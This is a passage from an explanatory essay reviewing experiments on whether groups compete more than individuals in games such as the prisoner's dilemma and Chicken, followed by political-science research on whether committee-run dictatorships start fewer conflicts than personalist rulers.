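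The teams' improvement is more impressive because they had less to gain from cooperating at first. In the early ten-round matches, an individual who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn 92 units more over the match than one who competed. A team that cooperated could expect to earn only 22 more, because its opponent was more likely to compete.

A market experiment by Tan and a co-author (2011) also suggests that groups respond to repetition. One side moved first and the other responded. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly when they played once, but in repeated markets the groups' behaviour was further from the single-round equilibrium. That would be sensible if the groups were looking ahead, but distance from the equilibrium doesn't show whether they were cooperating.

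### Whether groups leave people worse off

These experiments also bear on Charness and Sutter's claim, as reported by Kagel and McGee, that groups lower welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the players together earn less than individuals would. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the trust game, which Conversable Economist describes. One player receives some money and can pass any amount of it to another, and the experimenter triples whatever is passed. The receiver then decides how much to send back. Together they gain most if the sender passes everything, but a selfish receiver will return nothing, and a sender who foresees this will send nothing. Groups send and return less than individuals, so they lose more of the possible gain.

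In the prisoner's dilemma, the claim that groups compete more than individuals holds only for the first match. Selfish players lose the gain from cooperation only if they consider just the current round. Experienced teams achieved mutual cooperation more often than individuals did. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, teams that cooperated in the first round of a match earned an average of 91 units a round, compared with 83 for teams that competed.

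### What teammates wrote to each other

Teammates chatted in a window that their opponents couldn't read, so the chats give some idea of why teams changed. In the matches of uncertain length, 55% of teams began with a plan to compete throughout. Distrust of the other side was these teams' most common reason for their opening move, given by 42%, while about 20% looked only at the immediate payoff. Safety was an even more common reason in the ten-round matches, where it was the main one for 22 of the 24 teams that Cooper and Kagel list as competing in the opening round. This fits the view that groups compete out of fear. But individuals had no teammates to write to, so the chats can't show that teams were more afraid than individuals were.

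The teams were somewhat too distrustful. About 36% of them entered the first match of uncertain length planning, more or less, to start by cooperating and continue as long as the other side did. That is above the threshold of 26%, so a team that knew its opponents' plans would have cooperated. With the simplified payoffs above, it would have gained only about 27 units a match, or 11 US cents for each teammate.

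Teams usually talked for a long time, sometimes over several matches, before trying to cooperate. They first had to realise that both sides could earn more, and many did so suddenly. Then they had to work out how to reach that outcome without being able to speak to the other side. Of the teams that switched to cooperation on their own initiative, 53% wanted to lead by example, hoping that the opponent would see a cooperative move as a message and follow. Another 24% wanted to learn what kind of opponent they had.

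Teams risked little by leading by example in these matches. A team that cooperates while its opponent competes loses 70 units in that round, but gains 30 in each later round of mutual cooperation, so it makes up for one failed attempt in about two and a half rounds. If it expected a long match, it could recover the losses from two or three attempts. Many teams understood this and decided in advance to tolerate a couple of competitive moves from their opponent before giving up.

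Most teams reasoned well enough to cooperate, but not like game theorists. They discussed a plan for the whole match, rather than the next move, in only 21% of the conversations about their choices. They usually agreed on the first few moves and improvised after that. A standard statistical method that infers plans from choices alone classified 54% of early team play as versions of tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move, but research assistants who read the chats found such a plan in only 16% of cases.

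Teammates could also talk each other into mistakes. In about 6% of the team plans, the team intended to start competing around the tenth round because it thought the match must be nearly over, but the chance of another round was always 90%, however long the match had lasted.

Of the 32 teams that began the session by always competing, 20 were using a cooperative plan in their final match. Only 3 of the 26 teams that began with a cooperative plan were always competing by the end. Ten teams competed from start to finish in every match, so discussion did not lead every team to cooperate.

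### How much discussion contributes

Psychologists use a benchmark called "truth wins" for how much talking should help a team on a problem with a recognisable answer. Under this benchmark, a two-person team solves the problem if either member would have solved it alone. If each person has a chance *s* of doing so, the pair succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)². In the opening round of the first match of uncertain length, about 44% of individuals cooperated, by the same square-root estimate as before. If cooperation were an answer that teammates recognised once they heard it, about 68% of teams should have cooperated, but about 32% did.

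Cooper and Kagel made a similar comparison and found that teams started below the benchmark and later only just reached the lower end of its margin of error, so reasoning alone can't explain how teams behaved at the start. They interpret the results as showing that teams are at first more sensitive to the risk that the other side will compete, and then learn faster how to build cooperation.

In Cooper and Kagel's silent-partner condition, one member of each pair made every decision, knowing that the partner would earn the same amount. This helps to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of merely having a teammate. Cooper and Kagel ran four such sessions, with the same match lengths as in four of the team sessions.

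In the first round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 25% of pairings between deciders, 26% of those between individuals and 16% of those between teams. By the last match compared, these rates had risen to 56% for deciders, 44% for individuals and 68% for teams. No difference between deciders and individuals was statistically significant.

At the start, deciders hardly differed from individuals, even though they could excuse competing as a favour to their partner. This is evidence against the idea that people compete more because they have that excuse. Cooperation later rose by 31 points among deciders, 18 among individuals and 53 among teams. If these differences are real, having a silent partner explains over a third of the teams' greater improvement than individuals, perhaps because deciders thought harder when somebody else's money was at stake. But with only four sessions,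 chance could have produced the difference between deciders and individuals, or hidden a larger one. Discussion and joint decision probably account for most of the teams' advantage, but the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from having a partner.

The advantage of teams also depends on what teammates can say to each other. Cooper and Kagel cite other experiments in which teams did not gain the usual advantage if only one member could send messages, or if members could exchange proposed moves but not explain them. This supports the reasoning view, since a member needs an explanation to persuade a teammate.

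### Why teams get stuck

Teams also changed their behavior less often than individuals. In matches of at least three rounds, the outcome changed from one round to the next an average of 0.85 times per match for teams and 1.43 times for individuals. Among pairs that cooperated in the first round, 16.0% of pairs of individuals were no longer both cooperating by the third, compared with only 1.4% of pairs of teams.

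This steadiness was a disadvantage when a match started badly. After a round in which both sides competed, the chance of a different outcome in the next round was 5.0% for pairs of individuals and 1.7% for pairs of teams. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one change over the next nine rounds would be about 37% for individuals and 14% for teams. Often, the change would only be that one side tried to cooperate while the other kept competing.

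The chats suggest a reason. Teams that had settled into mutual cooperation or mutual competition changed 54% of the time when they discussed only changing, but only 13% of the time when they discussed both changing and staying. Both members had to enter the same choice, so either could block a change. Cooper and Kagel also mention "pluralistic ignorance", in which people who privately doubt an established practice keep to it because they assume the others accept it.

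A preference for continuing what they were already doing explains why teams of two stayed longer than individuals in both mutual cooperation and mutual competition. Better reasoning could account for the longer cooperation, since other researchers have found that individuals with higher cognitive ability are less likely to break off mutual cooperation, but it can't easily explain why teams stayed longer in mutual competition, which paid less. Disagreement within these teams favoured whatever the team was already doing, which is a different process from the one in Morgan and Tindale's groups, where disagreement favoured competition.

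### Games with accidents

Players in these experiments always saw exactly what the other side had chosen, but in Cason and Mui's (2019) *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies*, chance sometimes reversed a player's choice. Individuals and groups of three chose from a long list of plans for the match instead of deciding round by round. Some plans were lenient, meaning they did not punish the first competitive move, and some were forgiving, meaning they could return to cooperation after a punishment. Both features help keep an accidental competitive move from permanently ending cooperation.

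Groups chose forgiving plans and tit-for-tat more often than individuals did. But the most popular plan for both was to always compete, and they cooperated at similar rates overall. Discussion seems to have made groups better at planning for accidents without making them more cooperative.

This differs from the Amsterdam experiment, in which the possibility of accidents made representatives less generous than individuals. Those representatives sat alone and couldn't discuss the accidents with anyone, so talking may help a group avoid reading too much into one bad move. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

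Cason and Mui also ran a version without accidents, in which groups and individuals both cooperated 80–90% of the time. The payoffs made cooperation so attractive that it was worthwhile if a player thought the chance of facing a willing opponent was at least about 5%, compared with 26% in Cooper and Kagel's experiment. Because cooperation was already so common, greater fear or better reasoning could not make much difference.

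### Comparison with the psychologists' groups

The economists' results are compatible with those of the psychologists, who usually observe only the first match. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, cooperation changed little within a match after the first few rounds, and most of the improvement came when teams started a new match.

Individuals also behaved differently in the two kinds of experiment. In the American psychology experiments, they competed in only about 15% of rounds, which left groups little room to compete less. About 56% of Cooper and Kagel's individuals competed in their opening round. Players could usually talk to their opponents in the psychologists' experiments but not in the economists'. When Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let opponents talk freely, first-round cooperation reached 95–100% among both teams and individuals. Part of the teams' later advantage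 may therefore come from coping better when they can't talk to their opponents.

Team size is another difference. McGlynn and Harding found that size made no difference, but their sessions lasted ten rounds, so the finding doesn't show how quickly larger groups learn. A cooperative member of a pair can block a move to compete, but in a group of three that votes, two members can overrule the third. The three-person groups in the experiment with accidents did not cooperate more than individuals, though the accidents could be the reason.

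Members of the economists' teams also had fewer reasons to be loyal. They typed to each other anonymously and had no reason to expect to meet afterwards, whereas members of the psychologists' groups often decided face to face. If loyalty and the desire for teammates' approval increase competition, anonymous pairs should find it easier to set them aside and consider the payoffs. No experiment described here has tested whether face-to-face groups of three learn to cooperate over a long series of matches, as anonymous pairs do.

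Meeting new opponents may matter most for groups outside the laboratory. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, teams switched to cooperation 42 times at the start of a new match and 24 times by breaking out of mutual competition during a match. A new opponent has no grievance from the previous match, so a team can act on what it has learned without first repairing a relationship. Two groups that deal only with each other have to switch during a match, which teams were slower to do than individuals.

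## Whether payoffs, repeated dealings and talk remove the difference

Two groups that can't switch opponents may still cooperate if the payoffs change, if they expect to keep meeting, or if they can talk. The explanations for why groups compete imply different effects for each change. Groups that compete out of fear should compete less when the other side reassures them. Groups that compete out of greed or loyalty should stop only when competing no longer benefits their own side, and they may treat a reassuring opponent as an easy target. Groups that reason well should cooperate or compete depending on which has the higher payoff.

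### How far the two sides' interests conflict

The discontinuity effect should appear only when interests are partly shared and partly opposed. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, cooperating achieves nothing, so individuals should compete as readily as groups. Groups should likewise cooperate as readily as individuals when both sides want the same outcome, because they gain nothing by competing.

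Suppose that cooperating lowers a side's own payoff by *c* and raises the other side's by *b*. Across the four outcomes, the correlation between the two sides' payoffs is −2*bc* ÷ (*b*² + *c*²). With payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, *c* is 20 and *b* is 40, so the correlation is −0.8. If *c* rises to 40 while *b* stays the same, the correlation reaches −1, and mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual competition. If *c* falls to 5, the correlation is about −0.25, and a side gives up very little by cooperating. If *c* is negative, cooperating raises a side's own payoff and the dilemma disappears.

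Schopler and colleagues varied this conflict of interest in one of their 2001 experiments. As the conflict grew, groups competed more but individuals did not, so the gap between them widened. The prediction that the gap closes again under pure opposition is therefore supported by the argument above rather than by this experiment. The conflict of interest affected groups of women more than groups of men.

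Greed and loyalty can explain the wider gap, because a group loses more by being fair to outsiders when the conflict is sharper. Fear can explain it too, because the other side also has more reason to compete. The wider gap is harder to explain if groups compete only because they notice that competing earns more in any single round, since competing earns more whenever *c* is above zero, however mild the conflict.

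When interests coincide completely, groups may even do better than individuals. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, studied games in which players try to coordinate their choices without communicating. A "focal point" is an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, which helps players guess each other's choices. When interests were fully shared, groups chose the focal point more often than individuals did and coordinated more successfully. When interests conflicted, groups did not always do better.

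### Chicken, Leader and Battle of the Sexes

Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, compared the prisoner's dilemma with three games in which the two sides' interests largely agree:

- **Chicken.** Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does.
- **Leader.** Two drivers wait at a junction, where both gain if one goes first, the one who goes first gains more, and they collide if both go.
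- **Battle of the Sexes.** A couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, so each hopes that the other will give in.

The table ranks each game's payoffs, using the same four illustrative amounts for every game. Depending on the game, competing means driving straight on, going first or insisting on one's own preference.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one competes | Both compete | Did groups compete significantly more than individuals? |
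|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60 each | Competitor 80, other 20 | 40 each | Yes |
| Chicken | 60 each | Competitor 80, other 40 | 20 each | Yes |
| Leader | 40 each | Competitor 80, other 60 | 20 each | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 20 each | Competitor 80, other 60 | 40 each | No |

In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, both groups and individuals took turns getting the better payoff. With the amounts in the table, taking turns earns each side an average of 70 a round, while making the same choice as the other side never earns more than 40. The participants still saw themselves as two separate groups, so knowing they faced another group was not enough to make them compete.

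The effect appeared in Chicken, which has two equilibria. This qualifies the conclusion of Mifune and colleagues, who cited this research as evidence that the effect is absent from games with two equilibria.

Chicken also separates fear from greed, because a frightened player should give way. If A expects B to compete, A earns 40 by giving way and 20 by competing. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A can expect 40 + 20*p* from cooperating and 20 + 60*p* from competing, so competing earns more only if *p* is above one half. Groups that expected their opponents to compete should therefore have competed less than individuals, but they competed more.

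A different kind of defensiveness could still explain their behaviour. A side that gives way to a competitor ends up 40 behind, so one that hates losing might prefer to compete too, which leaves both with 20. Wolf and colleagues attribute the competition between groups to this kind of concern about doing worse than the other side.

In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues used two versions of Chicken that differed in how much both sides earned if neither gave way. The gap between groups and individuals disappeared when mutual competition paid very little. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack if both would be destroyed. If the payoff for mutual competition in the table fell from 20 to −100, for example, competing would earn more on average than giving way only if the other side had more than a seven-in-eight chance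 of giving way.

Groups apparently want to win, but will accept only limited losses to do so, which fits the 1992 experiment, where groups were reluctant to give up money for a lead. This is good evidence that groups respond to payoffs, but it doesn't show that extreme danger makes rivalry safe. The gap between groups and individuals can disappear even if some of both still compete, and in a real confrontation a single crash might be too many. The students also risked only a poor result in a game.

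### When the outcomes are uncertain

In all these games, players knew what each pair of choices would bring. Gong and colleagues compared a prisoner's dilemma of this kind with one in which luck affected the losses. Each side could cooperate by spending 45 units on protection, which also partly protected the other side.

| Choices | Losses in the certain game | Losses in the uncertain game |
|---|---|---|
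| Both invest | 45 each | 45 each |
| Only one invests: the investor | 65 | 45, plus a 20% chance of losing another 100 |
| Only one invests: the other side | 40 | 40% chance of losing 100 |
| Neither invests | 52 each | 52% chance of losing 100 |

The average losses are the same in both games, so a player who cares only about averages should compete in both. In the certain game, individuals cooperated in 78% of decisions and groups in 32%. The difference reversed in the uncertain game, where individuals cooperated in 22% of decisions and groups in 52%.

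Most of this reversal came from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 percentage points, while that of groups rose by 20. Earlier experiments had also found that individuals cooperate less when outcomes are uncertain, but a complete explanation must cover why groups' cooperation did not fall.

Group polarisation, the tendency of discussion about risks to push a group further in the direction its members already favour, does not explain these results well. Psychologists have often found this effect, and here it would have made groups cooperate even more than individuals in the certain game and even less in the uncertain one. Instead, groups cooperated less than individuals in the certain game and more in the uncertain one.

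Recordings of the groups' discussions suggest that the difference arose because uncertainty made members worry about risk and made the argument for competing harder to discover. In the certain game, 13 of the 14 recorded groups accepted every suggestion to compete for a higher profit. In the uncertain game, 11 of the 30 recorded groups rejected such a suggestion at least once, and 59% of the rejections were about risk. At least one member worked out that competing always has the better average result in half of the groups in the certain game, compared with 17% of those in the uncertain game.

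These figures partly support the reasoning explanation for the certain game. Groups competed in 68% of decisions in that game, but in half of the recorded groups nobody had worked out the argument. There is little sign that fear changed, since groups voiced distrust about equally often in the two games. Gong and colleagues thought, however, that distrust was less prominent in the uncertain game because those groups talked more overall.

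Gong and colleagues propose that members of a group avoid risks because they would feel guilty or be blamed if their advice led to a large loss. They cite an experiment by Charness and Jackson in which about a third of participants chose differently when a silent partner shared the outcome, and 90% of those took fewer risks. Gong and colleagues also suggest that when the profitable choice is unclear, members feel more pressure to be nice to the other side. They acknowledge that their data cannot confirm or refute either idea.

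The guilt and blame explanation doesn't depend on groups caring about their opponents, because investing was the cautious choice as well as the cooperative one. A side that invested had at most a 20% chance of losing 100 or more, while a side that did not had at least a 40% chance. A group that wanted only to protect its own members from a large loss would therefore still invest. The same caution could make a group more competitive where attacking first looks safer than waiting.

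Uncertainty about the other side's intentions has a different effect. In the Amsterdam experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues, students couldn't tell whether a small gift was deliberate or accidental, and representatives became less generous than individuals. Cooperating directly reduced the risk in the game used by Gong and colleagues, but it did not make these accidents less likely. Whether uncertainty helps groups cooperate may therefore depend on what they are uncertain about.

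The certain game also bears on whether experience makes groups more cooperative. Its three-person groups sat together and played ten-round matches against a series of opponents. On average they cooperated less than half as often as individuals, whereas the anonymous pairs studied by Cooper and Kagel overtook individuals. But the analysis estimated one trend across matches for groups and individuals combined, so it can't show whether the groups were catching up.

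### The prospect of meeting again

Even a greedy group has reason to cooperate if competing now would lose it more later than it gains. Cohen and Insko summarise a 2001 experiment in which groups cooperated more when they expected several rounds. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (2001) report in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction* that this expectation reduced competition between groups but not between individuals.

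The reduction occurred only in groups that trusted their opponents and whose members scored high on abstract thinking, measured by questionnaires about openness to ideas and reliance on intuition. Both conditions make sense if groups were weighing the future, because members have to imagine how later rounds might go and believe that the other side will return their cooperation. Fear may therefore keep a group from cooperating even when cooperation is in its long-term interest.

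An opponent can also make the consequences of competing obvious. In *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1998), Insko, Schopler and colleagues had some participants play against assistants who followed a fixed plan. The gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the assistants played tit-for-tat than when they followed a plan called Pavlov or when participants played each other.

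Pavlov repeats its last choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a side that always competes earns 80 in the first round and 40 in each of the other nine, for a total of 440, while a side that always cooperates earns 600. Pavlov returns to cooperating after each round of mutual competition, so a side that always competes against it earns 80 and 40 alternately. That also totals 600, and Pavlov gets only 300. Always competing against Pavlov therefore earns as much as always cooperating and gives a large lead, so it makes sense that tit-for-tat restrained groups better.

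In a second experiment, the gap was smaller when the two sides chose one after the other instead of at the same time. This could reduce both fear and greed, because the second side to choose already knows what its opponent has done, and the first knows that it can't exploit the other without an immediate reply. Groups also competed less if their members scored higher on a questionnaire about how much they consider future consequences.

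*Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* reports a more direct test. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters asked some participants to predict how their first choice would affect their opponent's second. Groups asked for this prediction competed less than groups that were not, while individuals competed little either way.

Asking a question takes almost no effort, so this is a practical idea for negotiators. The question's effect also counts against the view that discussion by itself makes groups look ahead, because the question should have changed little if the groups had already been thinking about how their opponents would respond. The question may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see, but individuals would have received the same hint.

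### Whether groups respond more than individuals

*Better to be safe than to be sorry* (Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser, 2006) explains results of this kind with a single model, "cautious reciprocation", in which group members are more calculating than individuals. Group members want to earn as much as possible in the long run and fear retaliation, so they cooperate when the other side does and compete when it competes. If so, groups should respond more strongly than individuals to a longer time horizon, a reciprocating opponent, a change in payoffs or a chance to move in turn. Lodewijkx and colleagues find support for this in their own earlier studies at Utrecht and in those of Insko, Schopler and their colleagues.

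In the model, fear is more helpful than schema-based distrust, because a group that expects to be punished for cheating has a reason to cooperate. Under schema-based distrust, a group expects to be cheated and so competes at once.

But much of the evidence that groups respond more has a weakness. Individuals in the psychologists' experiments seldom compete, so they have little room to improve. Suppose a change persuades a third of the competing groups and a third of the competing individuals to cooperate. Starting from the American averages, competition would fall from 51% to 34% among groups and from 15% to 10% among individuals. A small experiment might detect only the larger fall, and researchers might conclude that the change affected only groups.

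A fairer test needs individuals who have plenty of room to change. In Cooper and Kagel's study, more than half of the individuals competed at first, so they had that room, and teams still improved more. But in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, individuals changed far more than groups when the outcomes became uncertain. Groups seem to respond more than individuals to the prospect of future gains from cooperation, but not to every change in a game.

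Reciprocity also works badly when accidents happen. Suppose two players who copy each other are both giving six coins, and an accident reduces one gift to three. The recipient gives three in return, the first player copies that, and the low gifts continue indefinitely. Reinders Folmer and colleagues therefore recommend generosity, which means giving back somewhat more than one received.

Their results suggest why representatives find this difficult. In games with accidents, students gave more if they thought the other player wanted equal outcomes, and representatives were less likely than individuals to think so. In games without accidents, these impressions made no significant difference to giving. But the students reported their impressions only after the last round, so a run of disappointing gifts may also have shaped them.

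### Talk between the two sides

Talking to an opponent should make a group that competes out of fear less competitive, because the other side can promise to cooperate. It should have less effect on a group that competes out of greed, because a believable promise also makes the other side look safe to exploit. The 2003 review by Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals when participants could talk freely. Fear and greed together can explain this if groups doubt each other's promises more than individuals do and take more advantage of the ones they believe.

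In Kagel's 2018 experiment, by contrast, 95–100% of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round when they could communicate freely, so the two differed by at most five percentage points. In their messages, opponents mainly discussed how much more both could earn by cooperating and rarely mentioned punishment for competing.

Kagel's percentages are for the opening round of a game with a known end, while the psychologists average over ten rounds and conceal when the game will stop. Some of Kagel's players may have competed towards the end, as the experienced teams in Kagel and McGee's experiment did. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because groups in the psychologists' experiments compete in the early rounds as well. Takemura and Yuki found a gap between groups and individuals in all ten rounds.

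The time available for talk may matter more. The 15-second meetings in their procedure let people exchange promises but leave little time to explain a plan, answer doubts and agree on what to do if something goes wrong. A group's representative must also persuade two companions who did not hear the conversation, while an individual can decide alone whether to keep a promise.

Private discussion after a meeting may undo what the meeting achieved, as it seems to have done in Morgan and Tindale's bargaining experiment. But those groups had only one chance to keep or break their agreement. Kagel's teams had more rounds to play, so a teammate who proposed cheating in the first round was proposing to give up the gains that both sides had just discussed.

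Group size is a less likely reason, because it made no difference in McGlynn and Harding's experiment. But a loyal group of three deciding face to face might still resist an argument that persuades an anonymous pair.

Talk probably removes the difference between groups and individuals when both sides can explain why cooperation is worthwhile and have enough rounds ahead to make it so. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same groups either a brief meeting or an unrestricted conversation. If groups of three still competed much more than individuals after long conversations with their opponents, greed or loyalty would be the better explanation.

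Kagel's players could also use talk to restore cooperation. A side that competed early usually had to compensate the other before cooperation could resume. With payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20, it could do this by cooperating for one round while the other side competed. Each side would earn 100 over the two rounds, only 20 less than if both had cooperated throughout. Without talk, the injured side might not understand the offer.

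### Help from a third party

When the two sides can't settle matters themselves, an outsider might help. A mediator proposes solutions that the parties may refuse, while an arbitrator imposes one. In mediation-arbitration, the same person mediates first and arbitrates if the parties fail to agree. *Identity-b(i)ased Intervention of Third Parties* (Loschelder, Bündgens and Trötschel, 2012) cites Loschelder and Trötschel (2010) to support the view that this procedure is particularly effective when groups negotiate competitively.

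Their own experiments tested whether the third party would be fair. In one, 34 students at the University of Trier helped to divide 72 stocks between two negotiators, whose offers came from a computer. Some students believed that one negotiator also studied at Trier, while the rest believed that both came from other universities. Both sets of students proposed nearly equal shares when they acted as mediators. When they acted as arbitrators, students who believed that one negotiator was from Trier gave that person an average of about 37.5 stocks and the other 34.5, while the rest divided the stocks almost equally.

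Loschelder and colleagues attribute the contrast to arbitrators' power to impose a decision, whereas a mediator who favours one side will lose the other's consent. But every student mediated first, before seeing any offers, and arbitrated later, after the negotiation had failed, so what happened in between could also explain the difference. In their second study, arbitrators with ties to both sides were as fair as those with ties to neither. This could matter to rivals who can't find an outsider but can find someone connected to them both.

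Neutrality has disadvantages when the aim is to restore goodwill. Harth and Shnabel, in *Third-party intervention in intergroup reconciliation*, asked 124 people to consider a case of fraud between universities. People were more willing to reconcile after a conciliatory message from the other university, or from a third party that shared an identity with that university, than after one from a neutral third party. An outsider close to the opponent may be better able to speak for it than a neutral one.

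Halevy and Halali found that the mere possibility of a third party intervening increased cooperation, both between individuals and between groups, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. If the increase is the same for both, groups would become less competitive but would still compete more than individuals.

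## Whether ruling committees are more aggressive than single rulers

Research on dictatorships suggests that rulers whom nobody can restrain start the most conflicts. If the laboratory results applied directly to governments, countries run by committees would instead start more conflicts than countries run by single rulers. But the research on dictatorships makes a different comparison from the experiments, so both results could be right.

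A lone player in a prisoner's dilemma keeps her own earnings and answers to nobody. A dictator acts for a state and has advisers, so he is closer to a leader playing for a group than to an individual. His advisers also differ from the students in experiments. They rose through politics or the army, which probably favours ambition and skill at guessing what a superior wants to hear. They differ in rank, and a minister who contradicts the ruler may lose his job or his life. They have known each other for years and expect to face the same foreign rivals for years more. They could also lose their country through a mistake, whereas students risk only a few dollars.

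Ruling committees differ from laboratory groups in ways that could make them more or less aggressive. Laboratory groups cooperated more when they expected to meet a rival again, and the same expectation may restrain a cabinet. Unequal rank could make a committee act much as its leader would alone. High stakes might make members greedier or more cautious. Settling how governments behave therefore requires evidence from governments as well as experiments.

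### Conflicts started by dictatorships

The political scientist Jessica Weeks collected some of the best-known evidence. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she sorted dictatorships into four types by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were mainly civilians or soldiers.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can restrain the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine | Boss |
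| **Military** | Junta | Strongman |

Political scientists call regimes with an unrestrained leader "personalist". Weeks classified regimes using data on individual regimes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, then looked at which ones started militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most such disputes fall well short of war.

Weeks expected strongmen to start the most disputes, with bosses close behind, then juntas, and machines last. That is, she expected regimes with shared power to start fewer disputes, whether civilians or soldiers ruled. She found large differences between kinds of dictatorship, and machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Earlier research with Geddes's data, described by Peceny and Butler (2004) in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, had similarly found that single-party regimes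 were somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and personalist ones more prone to conflict.

Weeks gives two reasons. Insiders in a machine or a junta can punish a leader for a foolish war, which makes him more careful about starting one. Personalist regimes lack this restraint and also tend to bring violent and ambitious people to power. If the restraint matters more than the ruler's character, giving colleagues the power to dismiss a ruler should reduce conflict. If character matters more, the same man might be nearly as aggressive at the head of a committee.

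In the laboratory, leaders who had to answer to their groups competed more than individuals, but dictators who answer to colleagues seem to start fewer conflicts than dictators who don't. Both findings make sense if leaders do what the people who can punish them want. The students in the experiments wanted their share of the winnings and risked little by competing. Senior party officials already have power and comfort, and could lose both in a failed war. Weeks's distinction between soldiers and civilians fits too. She argues that officers' training makes them more likely to see the status quo as threatening and force as effective, so a leader who answers to officers has less reason to hold back.

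### The Falklands and Kuwait

*Dictators at War and Peace* (Weeks, 2014) examines the Argentine junta and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, among other regimes. Both invaded a neighbouring territory and lost, but the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the defeat, while Saddam ruled until 2003.

In April 1982, Argentina's junta, made up of the commanders of the army, navy and air force, seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by mid-June. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the president, lost office within days. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove his army out early the next year. He stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003.

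The contrast supports Weeks's claim about accountability, because Galtieri's fellow officers could remove him and Saddam's colleagues could not. But the danger of losing office did not stop Galtieri from invading. That danger restrains a leader only if he thinks he might lose the war, and the junta badly underestimated Britain's willingness to fight. Having three commanders gave Argentina little protection because all three made the same mistake. A committee is more likely to catch such errors if its members have different backgrounds and information, but a junta's members mostly come from the same profession.

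### Disputes over the military finding

The evidence on juntas is weaker than that on personalist rulers. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Nam Kyu Kim, 2016) compares three influential studies that linked military rule to conflict, including Weeks's. Kim notes that they define military regimes differently and disagree about the cause. Lai and Slater (2006) argue that military rulers usually lack a party organisation to keep them in power, so they start conflicts to rally support. On their view, it makes little difference whether colleagues can restrain the leader.

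Debs and Goemans (2010) stress that military dictators and monarchs are more likely than civilian dictators to face prison or death when they lose power, so they cling to it and concede less to other states. This complicates the case for making rulers easy to remove. The threat of removal gives a leader reason to avoid a bad war if doing so would keep him in office, but a leader who expects to be shot if he falls may prefer a risky war to a humiliating compromise.

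Kim proposes that territorial threats explain both military rule and conflict. A country whose neighbours claim its land would build a large army, which could then seize power, and the same claims would lead to more disputes. Consistent with this, military rule was more likely to emerge and last in countries with territorial rivals. Before Kim adjusted for these rivalries, military regimes were more aggressive than civilian ones only in disputes over territory. After the adjustment, they no longer started significantly more conflicts.

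If military governments prolong territorial disputes, the adjustment could hide a real effect by removing some of the harm they cause. But Kim got the same result with several measures of conflict and several ways of classifying regimes. When Kim allowed for lasting differences between pairs of countries, civilian dictatorships even looked more prone to conflict than military ones. It is therefore doubtful that military rule makes a regime more aggressive.

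Civilian personalist regimes were the most belligerent in Kim's analysis, which supports Weeks's emphasis on restraint. Monarchies were the most peaceful, although a king is also a single ruler, so the number of rulers evidently doesn't explain these differences. Kings may feel less need to prove themselves, or their families may restrain them, but Kim's comparison doesn't test either explanation.

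### Groups making foreign-policy decisions

Experiments can compare groups with individuals without the problem that different countries have different borders and histories. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large ones on habits of thought that make people more willing to use force:

- **Reactive devaluation.** People think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
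- **Intentionality bias.** People assume that an adversary caused harm on purpose.
- **Risk-seeking over losses.** People who face a loss gamble on avoiding it altogether instead of accepting a smaller, certain one.

Participants decided alone, in horizontal groups whose members had equal standing, or in hierarchical groups. Neither kind of group was significantly less biased than individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

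The result suggests that discussion doesn't correct such errors, but it doesn't show that groups and individuals are equally aggressive. To measure reactive devaluation, for example, researchers compare how people rate the same proposal when it comes from a friend and when it comes from an adversary. Groups and individuals could show the same difference even if groups were more hostile to the proposal in both cases. These experiments therefore neither confirm nor contradict the discontinuity effect.

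Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022) applied the findings to the war in Ukraine. Kertzer said that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to prevent this. That may be true of advisers who can only talk, but Weeks's argument concerns colleagues who can dismiss the leader. They might restrain him even if they shared all his biases, because he would risk being removed.

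A later experiment in the same line of research, *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), examined how groups judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to persist in a confrontation. Groups initially judged the adversary more resolute than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information, including costly signals, which are actions a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing.

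A group that thinks its rival is highly resolved could become either more careful or more aggressive. That belief is a reason to give way in Chicken, but in an arms race it may seem a good reason to build more weapons. Groups' reluctance to change their minds is a clearer disadvantage, because a rival may have to do more to reassure a committee than to reassure one person. Cooper and Kagel's teams were also slow to leave mutual competition once they had settled into it.

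### Choosing a costly fight

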